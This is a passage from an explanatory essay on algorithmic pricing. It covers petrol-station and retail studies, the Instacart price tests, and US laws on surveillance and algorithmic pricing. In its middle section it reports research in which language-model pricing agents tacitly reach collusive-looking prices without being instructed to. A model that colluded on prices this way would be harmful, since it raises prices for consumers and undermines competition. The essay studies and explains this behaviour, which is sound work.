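Studies of actual prices give more reason for concern. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites research in which German petrol stations' margins rose by 9–28% after they adopted pricing software, and an estimate that algorithms raised prices at large online retailers by 10%. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) adds that the software raised petrol margins only in areas with more than one station. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better estimates of what drivers would pay should have raised margins at lone stations too.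 It doesn't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts.

In real markets, algorithms also compete with human managers. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that results in such markets vary greatly because people use many different strategies against the algorithms.

### Language models as pricing managers

Language models can set prices from written instructions without 850,000 rounds of practice, so the objection about slow learning doesn't apply to them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have begun testing whether these models also reach collusive-looking prices when nobody tells them to.

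In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), four different language models each play the pricing manager of one firm. The instructions give the cost of production and tell the model to maximise long-run profit, but don't mention cooperation. Each round, the model receives every firm's prices from up to 20 earlier rounds, along with its own notes and plan. Any collusion has to come from what the models learned about pricing in training or infer from those records.

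Such collusion may be harder to sustain when firms use different systems. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) studies this with pricing agents based on DeepSeek-R1. It starts from the premise that tacit collusion lasts only if firms care enough about future profits, so one impatient agent could undermine it. These markets are small and artificial, and real companies could give their agents very different instructions.

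### Instacart's price tests

In Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), three consumer and advocacy groups describe a test of the grocery delivery service Instacart. In four US cities, 437 shoppers added the same items from the same shop to their baskets at the same time. About 74% of the items had more than one price. In Seattle, a box of crackers cost some shoppers $3.99 and others $4.89, according to 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025).

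Instacart called the price differences negligible and said it assigned prices at random, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). Consumer Reports, one of the three groups, estimated that the differences could cost a family of four $1,200 a year. If Instacart did randomize the price of each product separately, few families would get the high price every time, so the usual cost was probably much lower. Fortune (2025) reports that the tests aimed to help retailers learn what customers would pay, and that Instacart ended them in December 2025.

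### Laws on personal prices

Since November 10, 2025, New York has required businesses that set a price with an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted As Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* reports that the law survived a free-speech challenge and allows fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The notice doesn't show whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price. National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in July 2027, that requires some online sellers to say the price "was increased".

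New York's legislature went further in June 2026 and passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban most prices based on personal data. By mid-November, Governor Kathy Hochul hadn't signed it. New York City's council approved its own ban on November 12, weeks after Seattle adopted one. Maryland and New Jersey have restricted the practice for groceries.

Retailers say these laws will make them withdraw discounts. WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026) reports that the state bill would allow coupons for things a family often buys, but not a discount to persuade someone to complete a purchase. In the course example, a ban could leave students paying $14. But New York City's version exempts open discounts for groups such as students, so the website could still offer every student the $6 price.

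A random price test like the one Instacart described doesn't need personal data, and neither does a simple bandit that raises everyone's price from $10 to $14. Laws aimed at personal data would probably not cover either one.

### Competition law and independent algorithms

Under US competition law, price fixing generally requires an agreement between firms. *Learning to Charge More* describes a case in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. More recent lawsuits target firms that share software. Mondaq's *Weighing The Cost* traces the trend to 2022, when tenants' lawyers began suing over RealPage, a program that recommends rents to competing landlords.

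California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 1, 2026, restricts any *common pricing algorithm*, meaning a method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Companies may not use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce anyone into adopting its recommended price. A bill in the US Senate would presume an agreement whenever companies share competitively sensitive information through a pricing algorithm.

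Regulators are also looking for evidence about personal prices. California's attorney general began an inquiry in January 2026, and Smalley reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. There is still little public evidence of how common the practice is.

None of these measures clearly covers the case Calvano and colleagues simulated, in which each firm runs its own program and the firms have no agreement. *Learning to Charge More* mentions a proposed statistical audit that regulators could run on the data pricing algorithms collect, to check whether the algorithms' behaviour is plausibly non-collusive. The audit could flag suspicious prices without proof of an agreement, but legislators would still have to decide what a company that fails it must do.
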